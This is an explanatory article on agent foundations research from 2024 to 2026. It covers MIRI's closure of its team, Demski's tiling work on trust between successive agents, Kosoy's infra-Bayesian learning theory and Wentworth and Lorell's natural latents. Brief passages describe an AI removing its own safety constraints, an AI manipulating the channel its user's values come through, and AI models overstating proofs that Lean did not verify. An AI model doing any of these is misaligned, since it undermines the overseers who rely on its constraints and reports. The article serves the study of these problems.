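# Agent foundations after MIRI closed its agent foundations team, 2024 to 2025

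## What agent foundations is and why MIRI closed its team

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical definitions of what it means for a system to have a goal or a belief, and for theorems about when a system keeps its goals as it changes. They study agents in general, hoping the results will still hold for systems far more capable than any that exist. *Agent Foundations*, a topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appears, describes the subject as a set of "fundamental confusions about intelligent agents". People in alignment disagree about whether anyone needs to clear up these confusions first.

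The standard example is embedded agency. Textbook decision theory separates an agent from its environment, with actions going out and observations coming in. A chess program fits this picture well because it can represent the whole board, no move can alter its code, and it never has to predict itself. An agent in the physical world, by contrast, is smaller than the world it has to model, so its model must leave things out. It is also part of that world, so a full model would include the agent itself and the decision it is making. And the agent, or something else, can rewrite its parts. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), grouped these problems under that name in 2018.

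MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the organisation in 2000 to hasten smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He later decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into a separate, engineering-heavy line of research. Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, conceded at the end of 2020 that this research had mostly failed. The agent foundations team continued through the regrouping that followed, with support on a smaller scale.

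### The decision of 2024

In January 2024 MIRI published a strategy update that ranked policy and communications above research. The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Harlan Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, said MIRI changed its strategy because it had grown more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. Malo Bourgon replaced Soares as chief executive, Soares became president, and MIRI began hiring for a new technical AI governance team.

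When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put human-level general AI nine years away, which gives "in time" a fairly definite meaning. The update also included a dissent from someone at MIRI, who argued that research was the organisation's real comparative advantage beyond the short term, and that experience in agent foundations could be used to develop theoretical frameworks for regulators.

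At this stage MIRI still supported several research programmes. Five months later, in its June 2024 newsletter, it announced that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI capabilities advanced, they came to doubt that this type of work would yield "significant results within the relevant timeframes". Senior leadership had considered giving the team a new focus. It had also considered fiscal sponsorship, under which the team would have run itself while MIRI held and administered money that donors had earmarked for it. MIRI rejected both options, saying only that parting made the most sense.

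The newsletter mentions only Garrabrant by name. In August, Abram Demski (2024) confirmed in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had left too, and said more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then he had been out of a job for over a month, and the deliberations before the closure had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

At the end of 2024 MIRI said that alignment research, both its own and the field's, was going far too slowly to prevent disaster, but that it continued to fund some. A year later it was still doing a small amount of technical alignment work in-house. Rob Bensinger, who works for MIRI, told newsletter readers that MIRI's leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though he thought it was good that the work existed.

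### Whether theory can arrive in time

Some of those readers thought the closure fit poorly with the new strategy, because the value of a halt to AI development depends on what people do with the extra time, and the theory MIRI had just dropped is an obvious candidate. Soares and Yudkowsky's partial answer is that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of cognitive ability, but should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and then leave the problem to the smarter people who result. The critics had anticipated this answer and argued that those smarter people would presumably want to inherit as much prior work as possible.

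The objection shows that somebody should do the research, but not that it should be MIRI. One supporter of the team drafted an open letter against the closure, then dropped it after concluding that the researchers would do better in their own institution than in one that had little hope for their work. The objection is stronger against MIRI's refusal to provide fiscal sponsorship, which would have required MIRI to handle administration but not to believe in the research. MIRI never publicly explained what was wrong with that arrangement.

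A pause may never come, however, and AI may then advance too quickly for theorists to finish their work. Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that partial progress would still be useful, even on problems that would take humans decades to solve. Nesov expects AI systems to do alignment research eventually, with or without human help, and to start from the research directions that people have already made intelligible. Even a very incomplete agenda can serve as a prompt, while without one people will have to rely on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks the argument applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, because interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and similar fields have nearer-term uses anyway.

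Several people replied to Nesov that the handover might not happen. Nikola Jurkovic argued that the leaders of AI companies will decide what their AI workforce studies, so it won't work on research they don't respect. John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that no company keeps a lead for long, that companies sell near-frontier models to the public, and that outside researchers can use them to study whatever they like. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies will still hold most of the computing power, and Thane Ruthenis answered that they may stop selling access once models become dangerous enough. On the evidence of 2026, Wentworth has been right so far, since Demski, who works outside the companies, has been using commercial models for agent foundations research.

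Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines make such work ten times less useful. It also takes time away from policy and from the safety of existing systems. If the theory is misguided, it could entrench bad ideas, and theorists have an obvious motive for believing Nesov. The factor of ten is only a guess, but it is right to compare theory with the other work people could do, because Nesov's argument shows only that unfinished theory keeps some value, not that it is the best use of anyone's next year.

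What happens after the next few years may also matter. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates the probability of a scenario from how much good an effort would do if that scenario came true. By this reasoning, someone who expects very capable AI soon can still reasonably work for the case where it comes late. MIRI's newsletter mentions only the doubt about timing and does not weigh the scenarios in this way.

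### Demski and the tiling programme

One example of this theory is Demski's main research programme, "tiling". A property of an agent tiles if the agent preserves it when it modifies itself or builds a successor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for participants from late 2024, Demski also put the question more broadly as when one intelligence can trust another. If an AI system would remove its own safety constraints given the chance, its operators are in effect working against it and have to deny it that chance forever. Constraints that tile would avoid this conflict, because the system would preserve them itself. People might use the same mathematics to work out when they can justifiably trust an AI, or when an AI would leave human decisions alone. Tiling is also a demanding test of decision theories. Most existing theories fail it, because an agent built on them would choose to modify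 itself into a different kind of agent.

A theorem of logic posed a problem for the early work. The problem concerns an agent that acts only after proving, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. If this agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory, approving it seems easy, because the successor will take only actions that T has proved safe, and those actions will therefore be safe.

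The problem is that "therefore". The agent has to make the step inside T, and in general form, because it doesn't know which actions will come up. Write □P for "T proves P". The agent needs T to prove □P → P for every statement P of the form "this action is safe". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. So T can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only when it can prove the statement itself. If T proved □P → P for every statement P, it would prove it for "0 = 1", and by the theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

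So the agent cannot approve its successor on general principles. It could check each of the successor's actions in advance, but that defeats the purpose of building something smarter than itself. Or it could give the successor a weaker theory whose reliability T can prove, but then each generation has a weaker theory than the last.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) gets around the obstacle in a toy case. A program has to accept a piece of chocolate when offered one and decide whether to accept other programs as its successor. Every chain of successors must also keep accepting chocolate, and a program is good if all its chains do. The natural design accepts a program Y as its successor exactly when T proves that Y is good. This design is good, provided T proves only truths, but it cannot accept a copy of itself. For that, T would have to prove □good(Y) → good(Y)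 for every Y, including a Y that refuses chocolate. Since good(Y) is false for that Y, T would in effect have proved that it never proves a falsehood, and by Löb's theorem only an inconsistent theory can prove that.

Payor changed the definition so that a program is good* if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only those successors Y for which □good*(Y) holds. The definition refers to itself, but only inside the box, which logicians know how to handle. The program accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good*. To accept itself, it needs a proof that □good*(Y) holds whenever □good*(Y) holds, which is a tautology. The program now shows only that a proof will exist each time a successor turns up, instead of trying to show in advance that all later proofs will be right.

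The new program accepts the old program and everything the old one accepted. It still rejects a program that searches for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because that involves one level of provability too many. The larger problem is that getting from good* to good requires assuming that T's proofs are true, and that assumption has to come from outside T. Payor calls the trick brittle and specific to the problem, and credits the idea to a forum comment from thirteen years earlier. That such an old idea was still worth working through in 2025 is some evidence for MIRI's view that the field moves slowly.

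Demski has lost interest in this approach. He would rather establish that a system is very probably safe than have it prove a safety condition for every action. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 remark that Löb's theorem obstructs agents that must prove things but not agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had no positive results, but the paper sketches some for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. These results assume that self-modification is a separate class of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. According to *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski's next paper drops that assumption and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation.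 He considers the advance incremental.

Payor doubts that probability removes the difficulty. He replied to a commenter that something has to justify trusting the probabilities, just as something has to justify trusting the proofs. The best candidate he knows is logical induction, an algorithm developed mainly by Garrabrant that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A logical inductor comes to trust its own future estimates, but this is guaranteed only in the limit, which allows any finite amount of misbehaviour along the way.

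Demski wrote in 2024 that tiling results had "a long way to go" before they could yield concrete advice that wasn't already obvious. Of the people who had worked on the problem, he knew of nobody but himself who still did. Even fully solving the part he considered most tractable might reveal little about trust between humans and AI, because the solution would assume that the AI's values are fully specified, while people are unsure of their own. His assessment of the field was therefore close to MIRI's, but he thought more people should work on the problem.

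Since leaving MIRI, Demski has held research meetings that outsiders can join and has begun posting recordings. MIRI had for years kept its research private by default, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI, and highly secretive work left him feeling somewhat burned out. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. He also thought secrecy slowed the research because nobody outside could respond to it, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

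By November 2025 Demski was more hopeful. He wrote in *Research Reflections* (2025) that for most of his decade in AI safety, collaborators had drifted apart, because researchers in a field without agreed methods follow their own tastes. That seemed to change in the spring at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where a talk with Garrabrant about familiar material suddenly became relevant to his own work. The write-up of the idea drew on Garrabrant's earlier work on how to divide an agent from its world. A paper by Sam Eisenstat on the nature of concepts then made Wentworth's programme seem urgent to him as well. Demski warns that others may not share his sense of convergence.

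### What AI assistance changed in 2026

AI models improved quickly while the theorists were converging. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024, three months before MIRI's team left, the company's models could complete software tasks that would take a person about four minutes, and that two years later they could complete tasks that would take a person twelve hours. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Progress this fast bears out MIRI's fear that time was short. It also brings closer the AI systems that can do research, which Nesov's argument depends on.

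*What comes with cheap math?* (Demski, 2026) describes two months of work with Anson Berns, who had started coming to Demski's open office hours. They studied when a logical inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress can justifiably trust another representing AI as it improves. They worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Demski had it check everything in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs. He writes that the model was "over some sort of tipping point" for him, because he could keep making progress with it in a way that was new.

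Demski could not say with confidence that working this way was faster. Several times he found a big gap between what the AI had claimed in English and what Lean had verified, and he assumed there were more. Lean rejects invalid arguments, but it does not detect whether somebody has added a convenient assumption or whether the theorem describes anything real. Impressive mathematics is also weaker evidence than it used to be that its author thought hard. So Demski had spent a couple of weeks going through the results and rewriting them in his own words, and he expected to need at least a couple more for a rough draft. The model of trust was also still crude. For instance, it left out self-fulfilling prophecies and the updateless reasoning central to his earlier papers.

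The organisers of a 2026 training seminar run by AFFINE, a network that supports the field, quoted Demski's remark about the tipping point and took a cautious view. They argued that AI is improving fastest where problems are well specified and answers are easy to check, and that alignment has few well-specified problems. They expect progress to depend on people who can find the right questions, partly because it is hard to evaluate intellectual work that you couldn't do yourself. They offer no measurements to support this, and they have an interest in the skill being scarce because they run a programme that teaches it. Still, their view is consistent with Demski's experience, since the AI supplied proofs faster than he could judge their value.

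His project is also a fair small-scale test of Nesov's argument, because logical induction, an unfinished theory that people had developed years before, gave the AI a definite task. The project is weaker evidence against MIRI's position. Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that significant results would come in time, and proving theorems faster answers that doubt only if somebody can tell which theorems are significant.

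## Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, wants theorems about how well an agent can learn to act in a world it does not know. She takes her tools from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much data and computing time a learner needs. Kosoy worked as an algorithm engineer before MIRI began paying for her research. In an interview after MIRI turned to policy, she told Will Petillo that regulation can only provide more time and that theory is the best use of it.

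Kosoy made the case for her agenda in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). An argument that an AI design is safe usually relies on a series of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an assumption. If someone proves the design safe within a mathematical model, the remaining question is whether the model's assumptions hold. Cryptographers already work this way. A proof that a protocol is secure doesn't prevent people from choosing weak passwords, but engineers know which assumptions to check.

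Kosoy doubts that experiments can replace such proofs, because a trend in today's systems may not hold in larger or different ones. Climate scientists can extrapolate because they know the physics of warming. She told Petillo that AI researchers are like people who have found a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature but cannot explain it.

She also argues that every basic question about agency bears on alignment. If people don't understand some aspect of agency, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and an AI with it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target that designers are likely to miss when they don't understand part of how the AI works. The claim about misalignment is more doubtful, since engineers have often made things work safely before anyone could fully explain them. Kosoy would have to reply that a first failure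 here might leave nobody to learn from it.

### Regret and where the classical theory fails

Regret measures how much reward a learner loses by not knowing its environment in advance. Suppose it acts for T rounds and gets a reward between 0 and 1 in each. If the best policy for that environment earns V per round, the learner's regret is T × V minus its expected total reward. A regret bound is a theorem that caps the regret in every environment of some class. The cap is useful if it grows more slowly than T. With a cap of √T, for example, the learner loses at most 100 over 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and at most 1,000 over a million rounds (0.001 per round).

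Kosoy insists on "every environment" because a good average over possible environments would not guarantee a good result in the one people live in. Her starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which maximises its expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, and it would have this problem even if somebody could. Designers also need bounds to work out whether an AI could learn human values from the data it will have.

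Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, make regret bounds impossible. For example, suppose a learner could be in either of two environments. In the first, action A leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and action B leads to a reward of 0. In the second, the rewards are reversed. The learner has to choose before it has observed anything. If it picks A with probability p, its expected regret over the next T rounds is (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second, so it is at least T/2 in one of them. Theorists usually assume that there are no traps, but this assumption is awkward in a field concerned with catastrophes.

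The classical theory also assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. That is hard to guarantee, because the learner has to compute with its hypotheses and the world contains people, other machines and the learner itself. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice in the same way, neither simulation ever finishes. The learner can't avoid the problem by considering every environment, because no-free-lunch theorems rule out a prior that broad, as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out. Learning theorists call the case where no hypothesis is true nonrealizability, and they understand it much less well for agents that act than for programs that only classify or predict.

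### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with nonrealizability. Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the idea comes from imprecise probability, which decision theorists and economists had used before.

For each action, a Bayesian hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what the agent will observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions and leaves open which one applies. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it. The agent values each action by its lowest expected reward across the set, then takes the action, or more generally the policy, for which this value is highest.

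Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails, and the alternative is a certain 0.45. A Bayesian with a uniform prior expects 0.55 from the bet and takes it. An infra-Bayesian agent values the bet at its worst case, 0.4, and declines. Declining costs an average of 0.10 per toss if the chance of heads is 0.55, but saves 0.05 if it is 0.4.

The caution would soon be pointless with an ordinary coin, because both agents could estimate the chance of heads from past tosses. It makes more sense if someone can change the chance of heads within its range before every toss, perhaps after watching how the agent bets, because the agent then can't rely on past tosses to predict the next one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defends the worst-case rule for such situations, where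 the environment responds to the agent's policy or the agent's models are wrong.

The sets also allow a hypothesis to be true without being complete. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. The robot can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can describe the people around it only with a range of possible behaviour, which may depend on how it treated them earlier. The hypothesis is true as long as people stay within that range. This requires much less than a correct model of each person, but somebody still has to choose a range that covers what people do without being too wide to be useful.

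### The theorems of 2025

Appel and Kosoy announced that paper under another title, *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*. In its setting an agent chooses an action in each of T rounds, makes an observation and computes its reward from the two by a known rule. Write f(a) for the worst-case expected reward of action a under a hypothesis M. The regret against M is then

T × max f(a) − (total expected reward),

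taken in whichever environment consistent with M makes it largest. The environment may change from round to round and react to everything the agent has done, as long as it stays within M's sets.

In the coin example max f(a) is 0.45, so an agent that always declines has no regret, even if the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. This hypothesis alone sets a low standard, but the bound applies to every true hypothesis the agent has. If the agent also has the true hypothesis that the chance of heads lies between 0.6 and 0.7, the standard rises to 0.6 and the agent has to learn to bet. An agent with low regret therefore does about as well as its most favourable true hypothesis allows.

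The method generalises work by Foster and colleagues on ordinary, single-distribution hypotheses. Their "decision-estimation coefficient" measures how much reward a learner may have to give up under hypotheses that its actions barely distinguish from its current beliefs. When hypotheses are sets of distributions, a large set can account for everything a smaller set allows, but not the reverse, so Appel and Kosoy measure distance in one direction only.

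Their algorithm forms its beliefs by running a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis bets on the observations and gains or loses wealth according to its success. Another bettor profits when rewards fall short of the market's forecast, which keeps the forecasts from being too optimistic. The agent then picks actions that balance earning reward against gaining information.

Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are enough to determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow like a power of T smaller than 1. The pair also improved two known bounds. In one case, the agent plays T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions, where the environment picks each transition from a set. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is at most H√(S³AT), against an earlier bound of H²(SAT²)^(1/3). The new bound is much better for large T. Cutting the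 bound on average regret per episode to a tenth used to take a thousand times as many episodes, and now takes a hundred times as many. The other case is the robust linear bandit, a one-step choice problem in which rewards follow a linear rule. The bound there is also of order √T, and it now grows linearly with the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of quadratically.

This gives infra-Bayesianism the general theory of learning it had lacked. It also connects the agenda with Garrabrant's logical induction, since the algorithm's market works similarly. Kosoy found it encouraging that two theories that both grew out of thinking about logical uncertainty could be unified. She and Appel still think a fuller treatment needs a theory of agents that reason about their own reasoning.

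The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order √T in the episodic case. The theorem also does not address traps, because the agent faces the same hypothesis afresh in each round or episode, so no mistake can permanently lower the guaranteed reward.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies a similar idea to pure prediction. The learner may predict several possible labels, and the true hypothesis may also allow several. A prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Suppose the true hypothesis allows rain or cloud tomorrow. Then "rain or cloud" is a correct prediction, and "rain" is a mistake if the day turns out cloudy. "Rain, cloud or snow" is always a mistake because it includes snow, so the learner cannot succeed by naming every label each time.

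Kosoy proved that there are only three kinds of hypothesis class in this setting, where hypotheses, like infra-Bayesian ones, leave part of the outcome open. Up to logarithmic factors, the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee in N rounds is constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N. Over a million rounds, that means a handful of mistakes, about a thousand, or no useful guarantee.

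### Learning from structure

None of this explains how learning can be fast. An environment can have a short description and still take long to learn. Kosoy's example is a terminal that pays out only after the agent enters the right password. An n-bit password takes n bits to describe, but the agent may need around 2ⁿ attempts to find it. Real environments must have more helpful structure, since neural networks learn so many of them. Kosoy suspects that this structure is compositionality, meaning that the world consists of parts that one can often understand separately. She hopes to find what she calls a frugal universal prior, which would be rich enough to cover most of the world and still allow efficient learning.

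Her three 2026 papers on "stringological" learning (stringology is the study of algorithms on strings of symbols) study this in the simplest setting, where a program predicts the next symbol of a sequence with no randomness. Kosoy wants a predictor that runs efficiently, has a provable limit on its mistakes and becomes nearly perfect on a rich class of sequences. Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable ideal behind AIXI, meets the last two conditions. Deep learning runs efficiently and seems in practice to meet the third condition, but has no strong proven limit on its mistakes.

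In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) considers sequences that a short set of rules can build by joining pieces. The first two stages of the Fibonacci word, for example, are 0 and 01, and each later stage joins the two before it, giving 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. The thirtieth stage has more than 1.3 million symbols.

Her predictor divides the past into chunks, each either a new symbol or the longest stretch that has occurred before. While a chunk is in progress, the predictor considers every earlier place the chunk might be copied from and predicts the symbol that came next at the most of these candidates. After a mistake, at least half of the candidates were wrong and are eliminated. There are fewer than n candidates at the start, where n is the length of the sequence, so they can be halved at most log₂ n times. The first symbol of each chunk can add one more mistake,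 so the predictor makes at most m(1 + log₂ n) mistakes on a sequence of m chunks. For a million symbols, this bound is about twenty mistakes per chunk. In the Fibonacci word, the number of chunks grows only with log n. The predictor's memory use is also roughly proportional to m.

*Stringological sequence prediction II* moves from joining sequences to interleaving them, so that their symbols alternate. Kosoy describes a sequence by equations that either fix the symbol at one position or make two evenly spaced subsequences equal, such as those at positions 0, 3, 6 and positions 1, 4, 7. If m equations suffice, a polynomial-time predictor makes on the order of m log n mistakes. This measure captures everything the first paper's chunks do and more, but Kosoy found no meaningful limit on the predictor's memory. In *Stringological sequence prediction III*, Kosoy (2026) gets such a limit by requiring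 that all steps at the same level interleave the same number of sequences, and that this number come from a fixed list. For highly structured sequences, the new predictor runs in nearly linear time with very little memory. She leaves open whether efficiency requires this loss of generality or whether the loss is due to her methods.

These predictors are efficient learners that exploit hierarchical structure and come with proofs, which is what the agenda needed. They are also very far from agents, because they have no actions or goals and the structure they exploit is exact repetition. If random errors kept breaking the pattern, the number of chunks would grow almost as fast as the sequence, and the bound would no longer guarantee that the predictor gets even the regular part right.

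Kosoy used AI differently from Demski. For the third paper, she supplied the algorithms and proof sketches. AI models, mainly Claude Fable 5, wrote most of the text outside the introduction, worked out missing details and corrected some minor errors in her notes. She then reviewed everything.

### CORAL and physicalist superimitation

Kosoy and Appel work together as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's application for money to hire a third researcher, attracted no funding. It names three areas of work. The first, compositional learning theory, is the subject of the stringological papers. The second, multi-agency, uses infra-Bayesianism to study agents that cannot fully model each other. The third is metacognitive agents, which reason about their own thinking, and Kosoy expects to find a way of handling traps there.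 None of the 2025 and 2026 papers described here belongs to this third area, so they made the least progress on traps, the difficulty most closely tied to catastrophe.

CORAL also has a candidate alignment protocol, physicalist superimitation, which Kosoy formerly called PreDCA. The AI would learn a person's values and act on them. Most proposals of this kind have to specify which signals count as the person's behaviour in order to infer values from it, so an AI might take control of the channel carrying those signals or manipulate the person. They also tend to assume that people have perfect knowledge and act on it perfectly.

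Kosoy instead treats a human as a computation that the universe is running. As she described it to Petillo, the AI first works out which computations the universe runs, then which of those are agents, and then which agent is its user, by looking at causal relationships. Because it identifies the user's reasoning as a computation, it can draw on the user's thoughts as well as their behaviour. It models the user as someone who learns, perhaps imperfectly. The AI needs a theory of what it means for the universe to run a computation, and Kosoy's is infra-Bayesian physicalism.

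That theory's "monotonicity principle" means that an agent can never prefer that a computation not run, yet most people would rather that a mind in agony did not exist. Kosoy considers this conflict the strongest objection to the theory, and has said that every solution she knows requires accepting something philosophically strange. The protocol therefore remains semi-formal, and nobody has proved that it works.

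The material is hard to learn. Appel and Kosoy now advise beginners against their original *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* because its notation is obsolete, and recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. Kosoy has also mentored newcomers through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to its MATS page, her track was for people who had already proved difficult original theorems, and offered a weekly group meeting and detailed comments on drafts. The page also referred applicants to a critique by one of her former students.

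### Matolcsi's critique

David Matolcsi came to the programme from pure mathematics and wrote *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* in 2023, after three and a half months of study. He accepted that theories of ideal agents can be useful in principle. For example, nobody can predict a chess engine's next move by inspecting its neurons, but one can prove that perfect play avoids a simple checkmate and expect a strong player to avoid it too, because strong players approximate perfect play.

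Matolcsi doubted that the first dangerous AI would be close enough to any ideal for the theory to help. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind on new evidence, he argued, but knowing how infra-Bayesian agents differ from Bayesian ones would not have helped British generals predict his movements. Matolcsi expected powerful AI to be a mass of improvised heuristics too, but stranger than Napoleon. Kosoy guessed that the theory would still give useful insights into real systems if people viewed them as approximations of infra-Bayesian agents. The later papers contain no evidence for either view, because none compares the theory with a trained neural network.

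Matolcsi also found surprisingly few results behind the daunting formulas, although he thought the output impressive for what had been essentially two people's work. He reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood the original sequence. The later work does more to address these criticisms, since Appel and Kosoy's paper contains general bounds and an explicit algorithm, and it assumes no knowledge of infra-Bayesianism. Newcomers now have a better introduction, so his advice that they try the underlying problems in their own way before spending months on the formalism is less pressing.

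Another reader of the review objected to how the theory handles Newcomb's problem. In this problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the second box. Kosoy and Appel had assigned infinite reward to the cases where the predictor errs, so that a worst-case reasoner would ignore them and take only the closed box. The reader complained that this merely builds the desired answer into the setup.

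Kosoy replied that a newer version of the theory doesn't need the device, and that the important question is what an agent learns when such games repeat. A classical reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in these repeated games, but an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it as long as the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. She conceded that she was describing a standard for algorithms to meet and did not yet have an algorithm that met it. The 2025 paper gives an algorithm that does so for a broad class of problems, but it is not efficient.

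A company about to release an AI model could not use any of these theorems to show that the model is safe. The theorems about action assume that mistakes do no permanent damage and that the designers can write down the reward, but the hard part of alignment is that nobody can write down what people want. The efficient algorithms only predict sequences, and neither kind of result applies to the neural networks that companies train. Kosoy hopes that a future theory of deep learning will connect with hers, or that her theory will lead to different algorithms that people can build instead. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but wrote that most of the work lay ahead and that it was much harder to say whether the solution would come in time.

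## Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell, independent researchers funded by grants, start from the problem that nobody can write down what people want, which Kosoy's theorems about action leave out. They hope nobody will have to, because a capable AI may already have concepts close to the ones people care about. Its designers could then find the right concept inside the system and make it the goal. Wentworth laid out the steps in *The Plan* (2023). Researchers would first understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then choose a target among those concepts and direct the AI's own problem-solving toward it, which he calls retargeting the search.

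The plan fails if the AI's concepts don't correspond to people's. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, two models can make the same predictions but have completely different internal structures. An AI might predict every reading from a hospital's monitors without any of its internal variables corresponding to health.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations but explain them with different latent variables, meaning unobserved quantities in their models. Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

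### The two theorems

Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent L mediates between them if they are independent given L:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).

A latent L is redundant if each part alone determines it, so that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The conditional entropy H(L | X₁) is the average uncertainty about L, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. Redundancy therefore means H(L | X₁) = H(L | X₂) = 0.

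A natural latent meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. It can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives almost no further information about a distant chunk.

The first theorem is that a mediator M determines every redundant latent R, that is, H(R | M) = 0. Given the value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must always be equal because both are R. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so R has just one possible value for each value of M.

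The second theorem concerns Alice's latent A and Bob's latent B, and assumes that both mediate. It states that

Every B that Bob could use determines A (H(A | B) = 0) if and only if X₁ and X₂ each determine A on their own (H(A | X₁) = H(A | X₂) = 0).

Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. The "if" part follows from the first theorem. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ counts as a mediator, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ must determine her latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too.

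In alignment, Alice would be the person and Bob the AI. A commenter on *Natural latents*, the paper's LessWrong page, described how this might work, with the AI gathering observations and people working out what they care about from the AI's latent, without seeing the observations themselves. The commenter added that redundancy fails when ordinary sensors don't come close to determining what people care about, which is often the case.

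### Two examples

Suppose two instruments each record a hidden fair bit T and add an independent random bit, so that X₁ = (T, N₁) and X₂ = (T, N₂). Either record determines T, and the records have nothing else in common, so T is an exact natural latent. The pair (T, N₁) also mediates, but it isn't natural because X₂ does not determine N₁. If Alice used this pair and Bob used T, she could not recover her latent from his.

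Now let the second instrument misreport T 1 per cent of the time. T still mediates exactly and X₁ still determines it, but H(T | X₂) is about 0.08 bits, so T is only an approximate natural latent. For such cases Wentworth and Lorell prove that

H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med measures how far Bob's latent falls short of mediating and ε_red is the larger of the two redundancy errors for Alice's. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 bits. T carries one bit, so Bob's latent must remove at least 84 per cent of the uncertainty about it. Because X₁ has no redundancy error here, keeping the two errors separate lowers the bound to 0.08 bits. It can't go any lower, since Bob might use X₂ as his latent.

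The paper's example is a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether most of the flips were heads), and flips it another 1,000 times. The coin's bias mediates between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Most of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, for which the two batches may well have different medians. By the theorem, the bias determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits.

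### What the guarantee leaves open

The plan needs translations that people can carry out, but the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that anyone can find or compute it. Bob is allowed to use X₁ as his latent, so an AI that only stored its camera images could satisfy the theorem's conditions. Finding the concept "dog" in that AI would be as hard as recognising dogs in the images.

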